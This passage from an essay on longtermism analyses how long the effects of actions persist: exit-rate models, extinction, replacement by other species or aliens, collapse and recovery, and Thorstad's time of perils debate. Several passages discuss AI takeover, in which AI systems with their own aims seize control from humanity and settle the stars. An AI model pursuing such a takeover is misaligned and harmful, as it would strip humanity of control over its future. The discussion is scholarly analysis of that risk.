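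Growth also makes the total much more sensitive to r. When value per year is constant, the total is proportional to 1/r, so a rate ten times lower makes the intervention up to ten times as valuable. When value grows with the cube of time, the total is proportional to 1/r^4, and the same reduction can make it ten thousand times as valuable. For any fixed r above zero, decay eventually outpaces growth, but a temporary difference can still be very valuable. The lack of two permanent states therefore does not by itself refute longtermism.

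The thresholds depend heavily on Tarsney's cautious inputs. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk and an Earth-bound civilisation became a hundred times as valuable as today's, the work on risk would beat the health programmes at any r below about 0.006. Even with the cautious inputs, someone who gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance to settling the stars, and a further one-in-a-thousand chance to r being one in a million or less, should value the work on risk at 47 times the health programmes. But almost all of that advantage comes from outcomes whose probability may be below one in a billion billion, once we include the tiny chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism survives if we are willing to maximise expected value on such odds, and may not if we aren't.

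In a 2022 critique of an earlier draft, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that nullifying events begin only after the first thousand years, so a sceptic has to grant a thousand years of persistence before the argument about persistence starts. Tarsney doesn't strictly assume this, because his 2 in 100 trillion is the difference in the chance of survival at the end of that period and so should already reflect anything that undid the effect earlier. But his argument then depends heavily on that estimate. The critics point out that his imaginary thousand-year effort would include people in its 500th year who need to see only 500 years ahead, so its success would tell us little about what someone can achieve with money today. Tarsney replies in effect that early money can also prevent disasters that later money comes too late to stop. This is a good reason to think money spent now does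 more than the average, but it doesn't show that his estimate of the average is right.

### When the rates fall

All these calculations use fixed rates. Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring longtermism, noting that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers that worry us now. But an exit rate might fall over time, for instance because a regime becomes more secure the longer it lasts, or because a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it spreads.

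If the combined exit rate changes from century to century, the fraction of the difference that remains is the product of one minus each century's rate. Whether any of the difference lasts forever depends on whether the rates have a finite sum. Suppose the rate starts at 3% and falls by a tenth of its value every century, to 2.7%, then 2.43% and so on. The rates add up to 30%, and about 74% of the initial difference lasts forever, even though the world could leave either state in any century.

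If the combined rate falls more slowly, so that it is 3% in the first century, half that in the second, a third of that initial rate in the third and so on, the rates add up without limit, so the difference eventually disappears. But about 86% of it remains after 100 centuries and about 61% after ten million centuries, or a billion years. The difference lasts this long only if both exit rates fall. If the good state grows ever more secure while the bad state keeps its 1% chance of recovery, the difference still shrinks by at least 1% a century.

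Uncertainty about a fixed rate has a similar effect, as Tarsney points out. Suppose we think the combined rate is equally likely to be 3% or 0.01% per century. The expected total is the average of the totals for the two rates, 33 and 10,000 centuries, which is about 5,000. A fixed rate equal to the average of the two, about 1.5%, would give a total of only 66. If no nullifying event has occurred after 100 centuries, the low rate is probably the right one, and the chance of an event in the next century is only about 0.15%. So one cannot dismiss long-range influence by putting a best guess for r into the formula. The 5,000 doesn't deserve much weight either, because nearly all of it comes from the 0.01% rate, and both that rate and its probability are guesses.

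### States the model leaves out

The calculations also assume that we know which states exist and which actions lead to them. Fading can come from our ignorance as well as from events in the world. In *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, Webb (2021) imagines an altruist who receives signals about the future value of different projects, with noisier signals about more distant times. Even if a project's effect appears to last forever, its expected value may be finite and smaller than that of a project with near-term benefits. The exit rates in the two-state model can also represent this kind of fading if we treat them as probabilities based on our evidence rather than as objective chances.

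Leaving a state out of the model causes a larger error. Suppose the world will come under either a good government or a bad one, and neither can ever turn into the other. Since a and b are both zero, the choice between them seems to matter forever. Now add a third state, extinction, which is permanent and which either government has a 1% chance of reaching each century. The difference between the two governments then shrinks by 1% a century and adds up to 100 centuries' worth of the initial difference, exactly as if each government had a small chance of turning into the other. Extinction also limits how long any set of values can last, however entrenched.

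## Extinction as a state that is never left

It is hard to see what could reverse human extinction, since nobody would remain to bring humanity back and evolution won't produce the same species twice. By contrast, people can re-enact a repealed law or revive a defeated party. Predicting that extinction will last doesn't require predicting how anybody will behave, which may be why sceptics about other kinds of long-range influence make an exception for it.

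In the two-state model, the good state can be humanity's survival and the bad state its extinction. The exit rate of extinction is practically zero, so the total advantage of surviving is 1/a centuries, where a is the exit rate of survival. This is the average time humanity would last if it avoided extinction now, and preventing extinction makes a difference for all of that time. Greaves and MacAskill offer several benchmarks for it besides the billion years for which the Earth will stay habitable. *Homo sapiens* has existed for over 200,000 years, which suggests that natural hazards alone would leave it at least another 87,000 on average. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years. Dangers of our own making could make humanity's remaining time much shorter.

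### Three things extinction could mean

"Humanity is extinct" could mean that no *Homo sapiens* are left, that the Earth has no species able to build a civilisation, or that there is no civilisation anywhere in our region of space, including the stars our descendants might have settled. The return of *Homo sapiens* would end all three conditions. If raccoons evolved to build a civilisation, that would end the last two, and alien settlers around nearby stars would end only the last. The broader the condition, the more ways it can end, so an argument that the narrowest one is permanent doesn't show that the others are.

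The extinction of *Homo sapiens*, the narrowest condition, is close to absorbing, but few longtermists care about the species as such. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. If our descendants slowly evolved into something else, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, perhaps without any loss of value. Our species could also survive in a nearly worthless future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes an AI that takes power from humanity, creates such a future and keeps our species alive, much as we have conserved giant pandas.

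Greaves and MacAskill assume that total welfare is what matters, whoever has it, when they estimate the value of preventing extinction. On that assumption, the condition to worry about is the broadest one, an empty region of space. Someone who values human culture in particular could still regard its end as a permanent loss, but would need a different argument to show that the loss is astronomically large.

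### The arithmetic of replacement

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If all life on Earth died, or high intelligence never evolved again, he estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. On these estimates, preventing extinction would mostly affect who occupies our region, and to a smaller extent whether anyone does.

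He suggests that this might make preventing extinction worth, for example, 75% less than one would otherwise think. He doesn't show his working, but the two estimates reproduce the figure if we take both as exactly 50%. Another species rebuilds civilisation half the time, and aliens arrive in half of the remaining cases, so the chance that somebody replaces us is

50% + 50% × 50% = 75%.

The region stays empty in the other 25% of cases. If replacements would be as good as we would have been, on average, preventing extinction achieves something only in those cases, so it is worth a quarter as much as it would be if no replacements ever came.

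More generally, let r be the chance of a replacement and q its expected value as a fraction of the value of a human civilisation. Preventing extinction is worth (1 − rq) times what it would be worth if no replacement were possible. The table shows how the result changes with r and q.

| Chance of a replacement | Replacement as bad as we would be good | Half as good | Equally good | Twice as good |
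|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 150% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 75% | 175% | 62.5% | 25% | −50% |

If replacement is unlikely, the quality of the replacements hardly matters. But if the chance of replacement is 75%, preventing extinction does harm in expectation when the replacements would be more than a third better than us. How much we need a view about the value of alien or animal civilisations therefore depends on the biological question of how likely they are to replace us.

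The formula leaves out delay. Suppose civilisation never leaves the Earth and a new species takes 300 million of the remaining billion years to build another civilisation. The new civilisation could then make up at most 70% of the loss. If civilisations can spread to other stars, the same delay would use up only 0.003% of the time available, because some stars will keep forming and shining for about ten trillion years.

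The first estimate also depends on how humanity goes extinct. A virus that infects only humans would leave other mammals alive. But MacAskill notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's habitability. If a catastrophe killed every species that might succeed us, aliens would be the only possible replacement, and the reduction would be 50%.

### Would another species take our place?

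Nobody can rerun evolution, so the evidence consists mainly of when its major steps happened and whether they happened more than once. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligent life took to appear on Earth is similar to how long the Earth can support it. On current estimates, it took about four billion years, and the brightening Sun will make complex life impossible in about one billion more. There is no obvious reason for the two times to be similar. Carter's explanation was that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any planet stays habitable. On the few planets where it evolves in time, it tends to evolve late, and only those planets have observers. A step whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable is called a "hard step".

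Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turn this into a statistical model. They consider four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Each has a constant but unknown chance of happening per year once the previous one has happened. For each expected waiting time, they start by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10^19 years. They then update on the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that observers exist only where every transition happened in time. In the four-transition version, 89% of the resulting probability falls on rates that would give a planet like ours less than one chance in 10^24 of producing intelligent life, where 10^24 is roughly the number of stars in the observable universe.

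Much of this comes from the starting assumptions. A very long expected wait and an absurdly long one fit the fossil record equally well, so the result depends on the longest wait the assumptions allow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate how low that limit would have to be to change their conclusion. In a version with three transitions, the assumptions would have to exclude expected waits of more than 40 billion years for any transition to put even 10% of the probability on rates that give intelligent life a better than 10% chance. They consider such a limit unreasonable.

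Their main result also addresses a different question from MacAskill's. If humans died out and other mammals survived, only intelligence would have to evolve again, because life, complex cells and sex would already exist. In the paper's closest variant to this case, vertebrates can colonise land only after oxygen levels rise, about 800 million years ago, and intelligence can evolve only after vertebrates reach land, about 340 million years ago. Fast rates then become more plausible, but over 60% of the probability still falls on rates that give intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving.

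The timing is even weaker evidence about the last step alone, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that, once vertebrates live on land, a technological species takes an average of either 300 million or 300 billion years to appear, and that we initially think these equally likely. We should compare only histories in which such a species appears before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, because otherwise nobody would be here to ask. Among those histories, an arrival after 340 million years is only about 1.5 times more probable on the shorter wait, compared with about 300 times without that restriction. After human extinction, the chance of a successor in the next billion years would be 96% on the shorter wait and 0.3% on the longer, or about 57% overall. Someone who began with odds of nine to one in favour of the longer wait would put the overall chance at 14%.

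The timing is therefore compatible with MacAskill's estimate of over 50%, and also with a much lower one. These numbers may understate the prospects of today's mammals, because they don't account for mammals having larger brains than the first land animals.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may be no hard steps. They review geological and biological evidence but run no new statistical test. In their account, humans arrived late because the Earth's surface was slow to become suitable for them. People can't live permanently with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen settled near its present level only 400–420 million years ago, so the planet has been fit for humans for about the last 9% of its history.

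They also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once were really improbable. The first lineage to make a step may have filled the niche and kept others out, or later lineages that made it may have died out without trace. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic organelles from bacteria over a billion years ago, and many biologists thought this had happened only once. Researchers then recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently acquired similar structures 90–140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out a billion years earlier, palaeontologists could not have identified them as a second case.

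Mills and colleagues extend this reasoning to human intelligence. Crows use tools, octopuses solve problems, and Neanderthals, whom modern humans displaced, may have had minds much like ours. If humans are unique partly because we crowded out our rivals, our extinction would remove that obstacle to other species evolving similar intelligence. But crowding out can explain the absence of rivals only since our lineage became dominant, and by then the atmosphere had been suitable for about 400 million years. The long wait suggests that large land animals don't usually produce a technological species within ten million years or so, though it doesn't show that a billion years would be too short.

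The biggest open question about the last step may be how language arose. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a dispute in which some linguists and biologists think natural selection built language gradually, as it built the eye, while others think it arose suddenly as a by-product of other changes. Eyes evolved about 40 times, so a successor would be more likely if language also evolved gradually. If language needed a particular combination of individually useless mutations, it might never arise again. Mills and colleagues say that they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not falsified it, so neither paper gives much reason to be confident of a figure near 90% or near 1%.

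### Would aliens settle our region?

One of the works MacAskill cites for his alien estimate is *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) by Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin and colleagues. Many stars will shine for far longer than the Sun, so if advanced life depends on several hard steps, most of it should appear long after today. To explain why we are so early, the paper proposes that some civilisations, which Hanson calls "grabby", expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Life like ours must then appear before they fill the universe, so our earliness is not surprising.

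The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps in the Earth's past determines how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time. Hanson and colleagues estimate how common these civilisations are by assuming that our own date is a typical time for one to begin. They infer that the civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, since we would probably see slower ones in the sky before they reached us. On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

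If the model is right, aliens will almost certainly come, so MacAskill's 50% presumably allows for doubt about it. The model is very uncertain, because nobody has observed a grabby civilisation and the estimate of how common they are comes from a single date. The puzzle would also be smaller if planets around red dwarfs, the longest-lived stars, were poorly suited to complex life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that they are, calculating that something must make the surroundings of red dwarfs over 10,000 times less favourable than ours.

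Researchers also disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. The other work MacAskill cites, a paper by Olson, uses the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that this assumption would overturn their conclusion that intelligent life is rare, but they set it aside because it has strange consequences, such as making it hard to reject any theory, however bizarre, that posits enough observers. A forum post, *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, reaches a higher estimate than MacAskill's partly by assuming another contested idea, that people in effect choose on behalf of their exact copies elsewhere in the universe.

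The chances of the two kinds of replacement are also connected, because both a new intelligent species on Earth and aliens are likely if intelligence evolves easily and unlikely if it is very hard. Suppose it is equally likely that both chances are 90% and that both are 10%. Each still averages 50%, as before, but the chance of at least one replacement is 99% in the easy case and 19% in the hard one, which averages 59% rather than 75%. Preventing extinction would then keep 41% of its value. MacAskill's alien estimate is for worlds where intelligence does not re-evolve on Earth, so strictly it should already account for this connection. But anyone who treats the failure to re-evolve as evidence that intelligence is rare should put that estimate below their overall estimate for aliens.

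### Better than what would replace us

Many people who think extinction is the only route to lasting influence argue that, to favour survival, they need only believe that a future with civilisation is better than one without. They don't have to compare different kinds of civilisation. But if another civilisation could replace humanity's, they must also believe that human civilisation would not be much worse than its replacement. That requires judging the quality of civilisations in the remote future, which sceptics of lock-in call hopeless.

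A sceptic can reply that if we know nothing about the replacements, we should expect them to be as good as us. Preventing extinction is then still worthwhile, but has only 25% of its usual value on MacAskill's numbers. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to a series of forum posts, suggests that if aliens would claim most of the resources anyway and use them about as well, longtermists should work less on preventing extinction. Instead, it suggests they concentrate on making sure that any advanced AI shares human aims if humanity does spread through space.

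*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, another forum essay, argues that settlement by animals, aliens or uncontrolled AI may be worse in expectation than settlement by our descendants. One possible reason is that people alive today can try to improve a human future but can do nothing about an alien one. This is a fair point, but someone who thinks that attempts to improve a surviving civilisation will wash out cannot rely on it.

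The difficulty is greatest for AI takeover, in which AI systems with aims of their own seize control from humanity. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a takeover need not reduce the future population. An AI with almost any large-scale goal would want resources, so it might settle the stars and create a huge workforce of other AIs, whose welfare could matter morally. This civilisation would replace ours at once, and MacAskill adds that it would plausibly keep aliens out. So r is close to 100%, and preventing a takeover is worth 1 − q. If we must treat the AI civilisation as equally good, preventing a takeover has no predictable long-run value, though the takeover could still be a catastrophe for everyone alive at the time.

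MacAskill expects most readers to find that conclusion wrong, because they think an AI-run civilisation would be worse. He then asks why they feel entitled to judge that, but not whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. One answer is that human-run civilisations would be far more like each other than like an AI-run one. He replies that human-run futures probably also differ enormously in value.

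His argument shows that the sceptic can't reject all comparisons of quality and still give long-run reasons to prevent AI takeover, but not that all such comparisons are equally hard. If the AIs felt nothing and cared about nothing of value, anyone who measures value by welfare could judge their civilisation worth less than ours without predicting much else about it, whereas choosing between two human powers requires knowing how their institutions would develop. But the easier judgement depends on the AIs lacking welfare, and Greaves and MacAskill think conscious AI is quite possible.

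A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth ...* points out that AI takeover would be worse than ordinary extinction if the AI civilisation were worthless. After extinction from a nuclear war, aliens could still settle the region, but a hostile AI would occupy it and shut them out. On MacAskill's two estimates, and counting every non-AI civilisation as equally good, extinction loses 25% of the region's potential value and takeover by a worthless AI loses all of it.

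### Collapse with recovery

A catastrophe can also destroy civilisation and leave survivors. Collapse is not an absorbing state if the survivors can rebuild, which would not require a new species or alien visitors. Its long-run harm depends on how it changes the probabilities of later outcomes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industrial civilisation has a 60% chance of reaching lasting safety, a 10% chance of dying out and a 30% chance of collapsing first. After a collapse, the survivors rebuild 90% of the time and otherwise die out. The chance s of eventually reaching safety satisfies

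s = 60% + 30% × 90% × s,

which gives about 82%. Just after a collapse the chance is 90% of that, or 74%. The collapse has cost eight percentage points, while extinction would have cost all 82, so in the long run it is a tenth as bad.

This assumes that a rebuilt civilisation has the same chances as the first. A comment on the forum post *Fruit picking as an existential risk* raises the worry that each collapse uses up more resources, and that even one might permanently prevent expansion to the stars. Suppose the first industrial age used up the most accessible fuels and ores, so that a rebuilt civilisation has only a 30% chance of reaching safety and a 60% chance of collapsing again. The chance of eventually reaching safety is then 78% before the first collapse and 59% after it, and a single collapse is about a quarter as bad as extinction. If survivors could never rebuild, collapse would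 be as permanent as extinction, even with millions of people still alive.

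## Whether survival can become as permanent as extinction

The comparison between collapse and extinction assumed that civilisation can reach lasting safety. Survival, unlike extinction, can end in any century, and the value of protecting it depends heavily on whether that will always be true.

Greaves and MacAskill leave unclear whether survival can become as permanent as extinction. They count humanity's present existence as a persistent state, but the third condition of their recipe is that the world is not yet in such a state. The risk of extinction in any given period might already be tiny, leaving little danger to remove. Or survival might be precarious today and become secure later, in which case secure survival is the persistent state still to be reached.

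Greaves and MacAskill's figures suggest that survival is not yet secure. Their lowest population estimate assumes that civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries. For civilisation to last that long on average, a constant extinction risk would have to be about 0.01% per century. But they also think that even a highly conservative assessment would give at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe, as bad as extinction or worse, in the coming century. If that risk alone stayed at 0.1% per century, civilisation would last about 1,000 centuries on average.

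### If the risk never falls

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, David Thorstad (2022) works out what follows if survival never becomes secure. He addresses people who think the present risk is very high, for instance 20% this century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by then. Thorstad does not dispute total utilitarianism or maximising expected value, because he wants an argument that could persuade these pessimists on their own terms.

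He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence is worth the same amount, v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. Let W be the expected value of the future, counting a century only if humanity survives it. With probability 1 − r, humanity gets through the present century, gains v and faces the same prospects again. So

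W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r.

Surviving the present century is therefore worth v + W, which equals v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, raises the chance of surviving by fr, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r, because a higher r leaves more danger to remove but shortens the future that survivors can expect by the same factor. The future is worth four centuries at a risk of 20% and 999 at 0.1%, but in both cases halving this century's risk is worth half a century and eliminating it is worth one century.

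Uncertainty about which constant rate is the true one does not make reducing this century's risk more valuable. Suppose we assign a 99% chance to an extinction risk of 20% per century and a 1% chance to a risk of one in a million. Humanity's expected duration is then about 10,000 centuries, so its survival counts as a persistent state. But cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v at either rate, and therefore 0.1v overall. The cut is worth no more at the lower rate because, although humanity can expect to last much longer, there is much less risk to remove.

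Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might help the pessimists. Measuring the cut in percentage points weakens their case, because taking one point off the risk is worth 0.5 centuries of value when the risk is 2% and only 0.05 when it is 20%. At 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth five-ninths of a century, and even a permanent 90% cut would be worth only 45 centuries.

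Growth in value does more to strengthen the case for reducing risk, but mainly if the risk is low. If the Nth century is worth N² times the first, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 4.5 times as much as the first century when the risk is 20% per century, and about five million times as much when it is 0.02%. A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, adds the case where value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled the stars in every direction. The same cut is then worth about 60 times as much as the first century if the risk is 20%. This assumes that the expansion begins now, and any delay would greatly reduce the figure.

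A gain of fv can be sizeable without being astronomical. Greaves and MacAskill compare long-term projects with antimalarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending on the dangers of advanced AI would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. On their lowest estimate of future population, each $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives. If the risk is a constant 20% per century and each century has ten billion lives, the same reduction is worth 0.05 lives per $100, which is 1/2,000 of their figure but twice as much as bednets achieve. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

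### A time of perils

Thorstad argues that the pessimists' best way out is the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk will stay high for a few centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. If each century of survival has value v, humanity's future is worth about 10,000v once it reaches the safe period. Surviving the present century is worth about 8,000v, because humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next and reaching that period. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is therefore worth about 160v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stayed at 20% in every century.

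The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of value, for the same 10% cut under different assumptions. The risk during the perilous period is always 20% per century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

So the perilous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. *High risk, low reward* illustrates why the period must be short, using the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long, happy life will follow, large sacrifices to survive the weekend make sense. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

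The hypothesis also makes sense of the recipe's third condition, because a perilous world is in neither of the two persistent states, extinction and secure survival. Ord calls the secure state existential security, in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. An action can then help by bringing security sooner or by reducing the present danger. In the example, ending the perilous period a century early would be worth about 1,600 centuries, as much as removing all of this century's risk.

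### Why the risk might fall

Pessimists think the risk is high because humanity has developed technologies that could destroy it. Later technologies will probably be more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk will rise. Cutting it from 20% to 0.01% would be a 2,000-fold reduction. Our ancestors faced a rate about that low, since Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have estimated that natural hazards threaten humanity with extinction less than once in 870,000 years, or about 0.01% per century. But our ancestors were safe from their own technology because they had so little of it, and few people hope to become safe again by giving technology up.

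Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power was growing faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals don't. Thorstad objects that neither explains why humanity would become wiser soon or how that would reduce risk so much. The largest states already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a united world would consider the interests of at most twenty times as many people. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than themselves.

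States build dangerous weapons partly because they fear each other. Unity would remove that motive as well as create a larger constituency, but the calculation about unity leaves out the loss of the motive, which is one of the main effects. People may not need extra patience, since a risk of 20% per century is about 0.2% per year for every living person, which gives even the selfish and impatient a strong reason to act. If the pessimists are right about the risk, the obstacle is more likely to be disbelief, or the inability of any single voter or country to do much alone. These replies make a large reduction in risk easier to imagine, but they don't show that it will happen.

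**Space settlement.** A catastrophe on one planet might spare people on others. Thorstad replies that this protects mainly against natural disasters, and Ord puts the risk from those at only one in 10,000 for the next century. Ord attributes much of the total risk to engineered pathogens and AI systems with aims of their own, and both could probably reach Mars. People spread over many light years might have years of warning, but spreading that far would take many millennia. At a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving even 20 centuries is about 1%. Rendall (2024) criticizes Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils* but agrees that dealing with dangers one at a time will not be enough.

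Settling more planets also can't push the risk below the chance of a disaster that reaches every settlement at once. If such disasters account for 1 percentage point of the present 20% risk per century, the risk never falls below 1% per century. With that minimum, the 10% cut in the table is worth less than two centuries.

**Economic growth and safer technology.** As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Some economists expect pollution to rise with income at first, then fall for the same reasons, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in 2020. In his model, risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. If society divides its workers and researchers optimally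 between the two, the risk eventually falls towards zero under a range of conditions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds a similar shift towards safety in standard growth models and concludes that these models are consistent with the data.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. Most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from advances in machine learning and biology, which people could make without consuming more. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it, so Ord thinks it would be unwise to develop such a system. Finally, countries are unlikely to reach the optimal allocation, because safety benefits the whole world and each country would prefer to let others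 pay for it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, answer the point about consumption with a model in which technology raises the risk. Consumption is Ax, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of its potential that society uses. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is greater than α. If x never changed, the risk would grow with technology and extinction would be certain. But society can lower x as it grows richer. For example, if α = 1, β = 2 and x falls by 41% each time A doubles, each doubling cuts the yearly risk by 29% and still raises consumption by 19%. If technology also grows at a steady rate, the yearly risks add up to a finite total over all time, so humanity has some chance of never destroying itself.

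Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a planner would cut risk fast enough to make permanent survival possible if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption rises, even if the planner cares less about later years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible, especially if AI makes the economy grow fast.

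The model's weak point is its assumption that β is greater than α, which implies that better technology always makes society safer at a fixed level of consumption. The model therefore assumes that enough restraint can always make society safe. In Thorstad's asteroid example, restraint might not be enough, because the technology needed for protection brings a danger of its own. In a forum discussion with the same title as Thorstad's paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a contributor suspected that the 2020 model's results also depended on an assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly, but they had not checked.

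The new model counts against the idea that humanity could be safe by halting technological development. If today's technology already carries some yearly risk, halting would keep that risk in place forever, and a catastrophe would eventually happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology, provided that everything that affects safety speeds up together. If the danger came from developing each new technology rather than possessing it, halting would remove the danger, and going faster might make no difference.

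### How likely a safe future has to be

Thorstad concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in a blog post that it doesn't need to be probable. If the two-century version with a later risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance of being true, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth at least 1.6 centuries in expectation, or 16 times what it is worth under constant risk. Even if that chance is one in 1,600, the possibility of safety adds as much value to the cut as it would have under constant risk.

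In a December 2025 post, *The nontrivial probability gambit*, Thorstad answers that being possible isn't enough to give a claim a 1% chance. The version of the hypothesis that matters combines the claims that risk is very high now, will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. He compares this to the idea that a dictator named Carol will one day torture everyone for a very long time, which would also matter enormously if it were true. He sees no reason to assume that the whole combination has a probability near 1%, or even one in 100,000.

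In a comment on the post, Chappell objected that the future with Carol is far less credible than a time of perils, and that he had used 1% only as an illustration. He was making a point about expected value, because the original paper had treated an inconclusive case against the hypothesis as enough to set it aside.

Chappell's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't settle the probability. Thorstad's claims also support each other, so multiplying their separate probabilities would make the combination look too unlikely. Pessimists already accept that the risk is high now, and anything strong enough to reduce it 2,000-fold would be less likely than a small improvement to disappear by accident. A probability like one in a million billion is therefore hard to justify. But a 1% chance of safety gives only 1% of the value in the table, which removes much of the supposedly astronomical value.

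Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, suggests that the stakes could stay high even if humanity is doomed in the long run, because advanced technology might create immense welfare before the end. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century forever, but every century from the third onwards is worth a thousand times as much as this one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 64 centuries like today's, although survival never becomes secure. This argument depends on how fast welfare could grow, and *High risk, low reward* points out that welfare need not keep pace with wealth, since someone a million times richer is not a million times better off.

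### Whether security would need lasting institutions

The value of a low extinction risk depends on how long it stays low. Suppose a world has no risk of extinction, but each century there is a 1% chance that its protections fail and the risk returns permanently to 20%. Reaching that world would be worth about 104 centuries, roughly a hundredth of the value of reaching one where the risk stays at 0.01% per century. If people could restore security after every failure by surviving two more centuries at 20% risk, it would be worth about 280 centuries. Thorstad doubts that any institution founded today to reduce risk could last for millions of years, or produce successors that did.

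Some kinds of security might not depend on institutions. If defences against new pathogens became cheap and always worked faster than the pathogens spread, they could survive a change of government. Great distances between settlements would also protect people without any enforcement.

The growth model, however, needs a policy that never lapses. After ten doublings of technology in the earlier example, people consume almost six times as much as at the start, but they could consume about 180 times more by dropping their restraint. They might not be tempted, since extra consumption would add little to their lives. But a comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that the fear of being conquered can drive countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. A lasting policy of restraint would therefore also have to keep rivals from arming against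 each other, which seems to require either a treaty that nobody can leave or a single power over everyone. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of one such power.

Any such arrangement would be a form of lock-in. It could be narrow, permanently banning a few technologies and leaving people free to change everything else. But a body able to stop every state and laboratory from building a weapon would have the means to stop them from doing many other things. So the value of security also depends on who would run the arrangement. If a secure order had a 25% chance of being as bad as a good one would be good, the 160 centuries would shrink to about 80, and at 50% to almost nothing.

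Some people think that preventing extinction has lasting value but that nobody can make institutions last. If they also think the present risk is high, they need survival to become secure, and they have to explain how technology or distance could keep it secure without lasting institutions.

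## Preserving values and institutions with artificial general intelligence

The policy of restraint in the growth model would have to last longer than any government has. In *AGI and Lock-in*, first posted in 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that once AGI exists, people could build institutions that would competently pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

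They argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one, and they allow that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals even its founders could never change. But if people could make many different sets of values permanent, there would be several persistent states that differ in value, as the first two of Greaves and MacAskill's four conditions require.

The argument has four premises:

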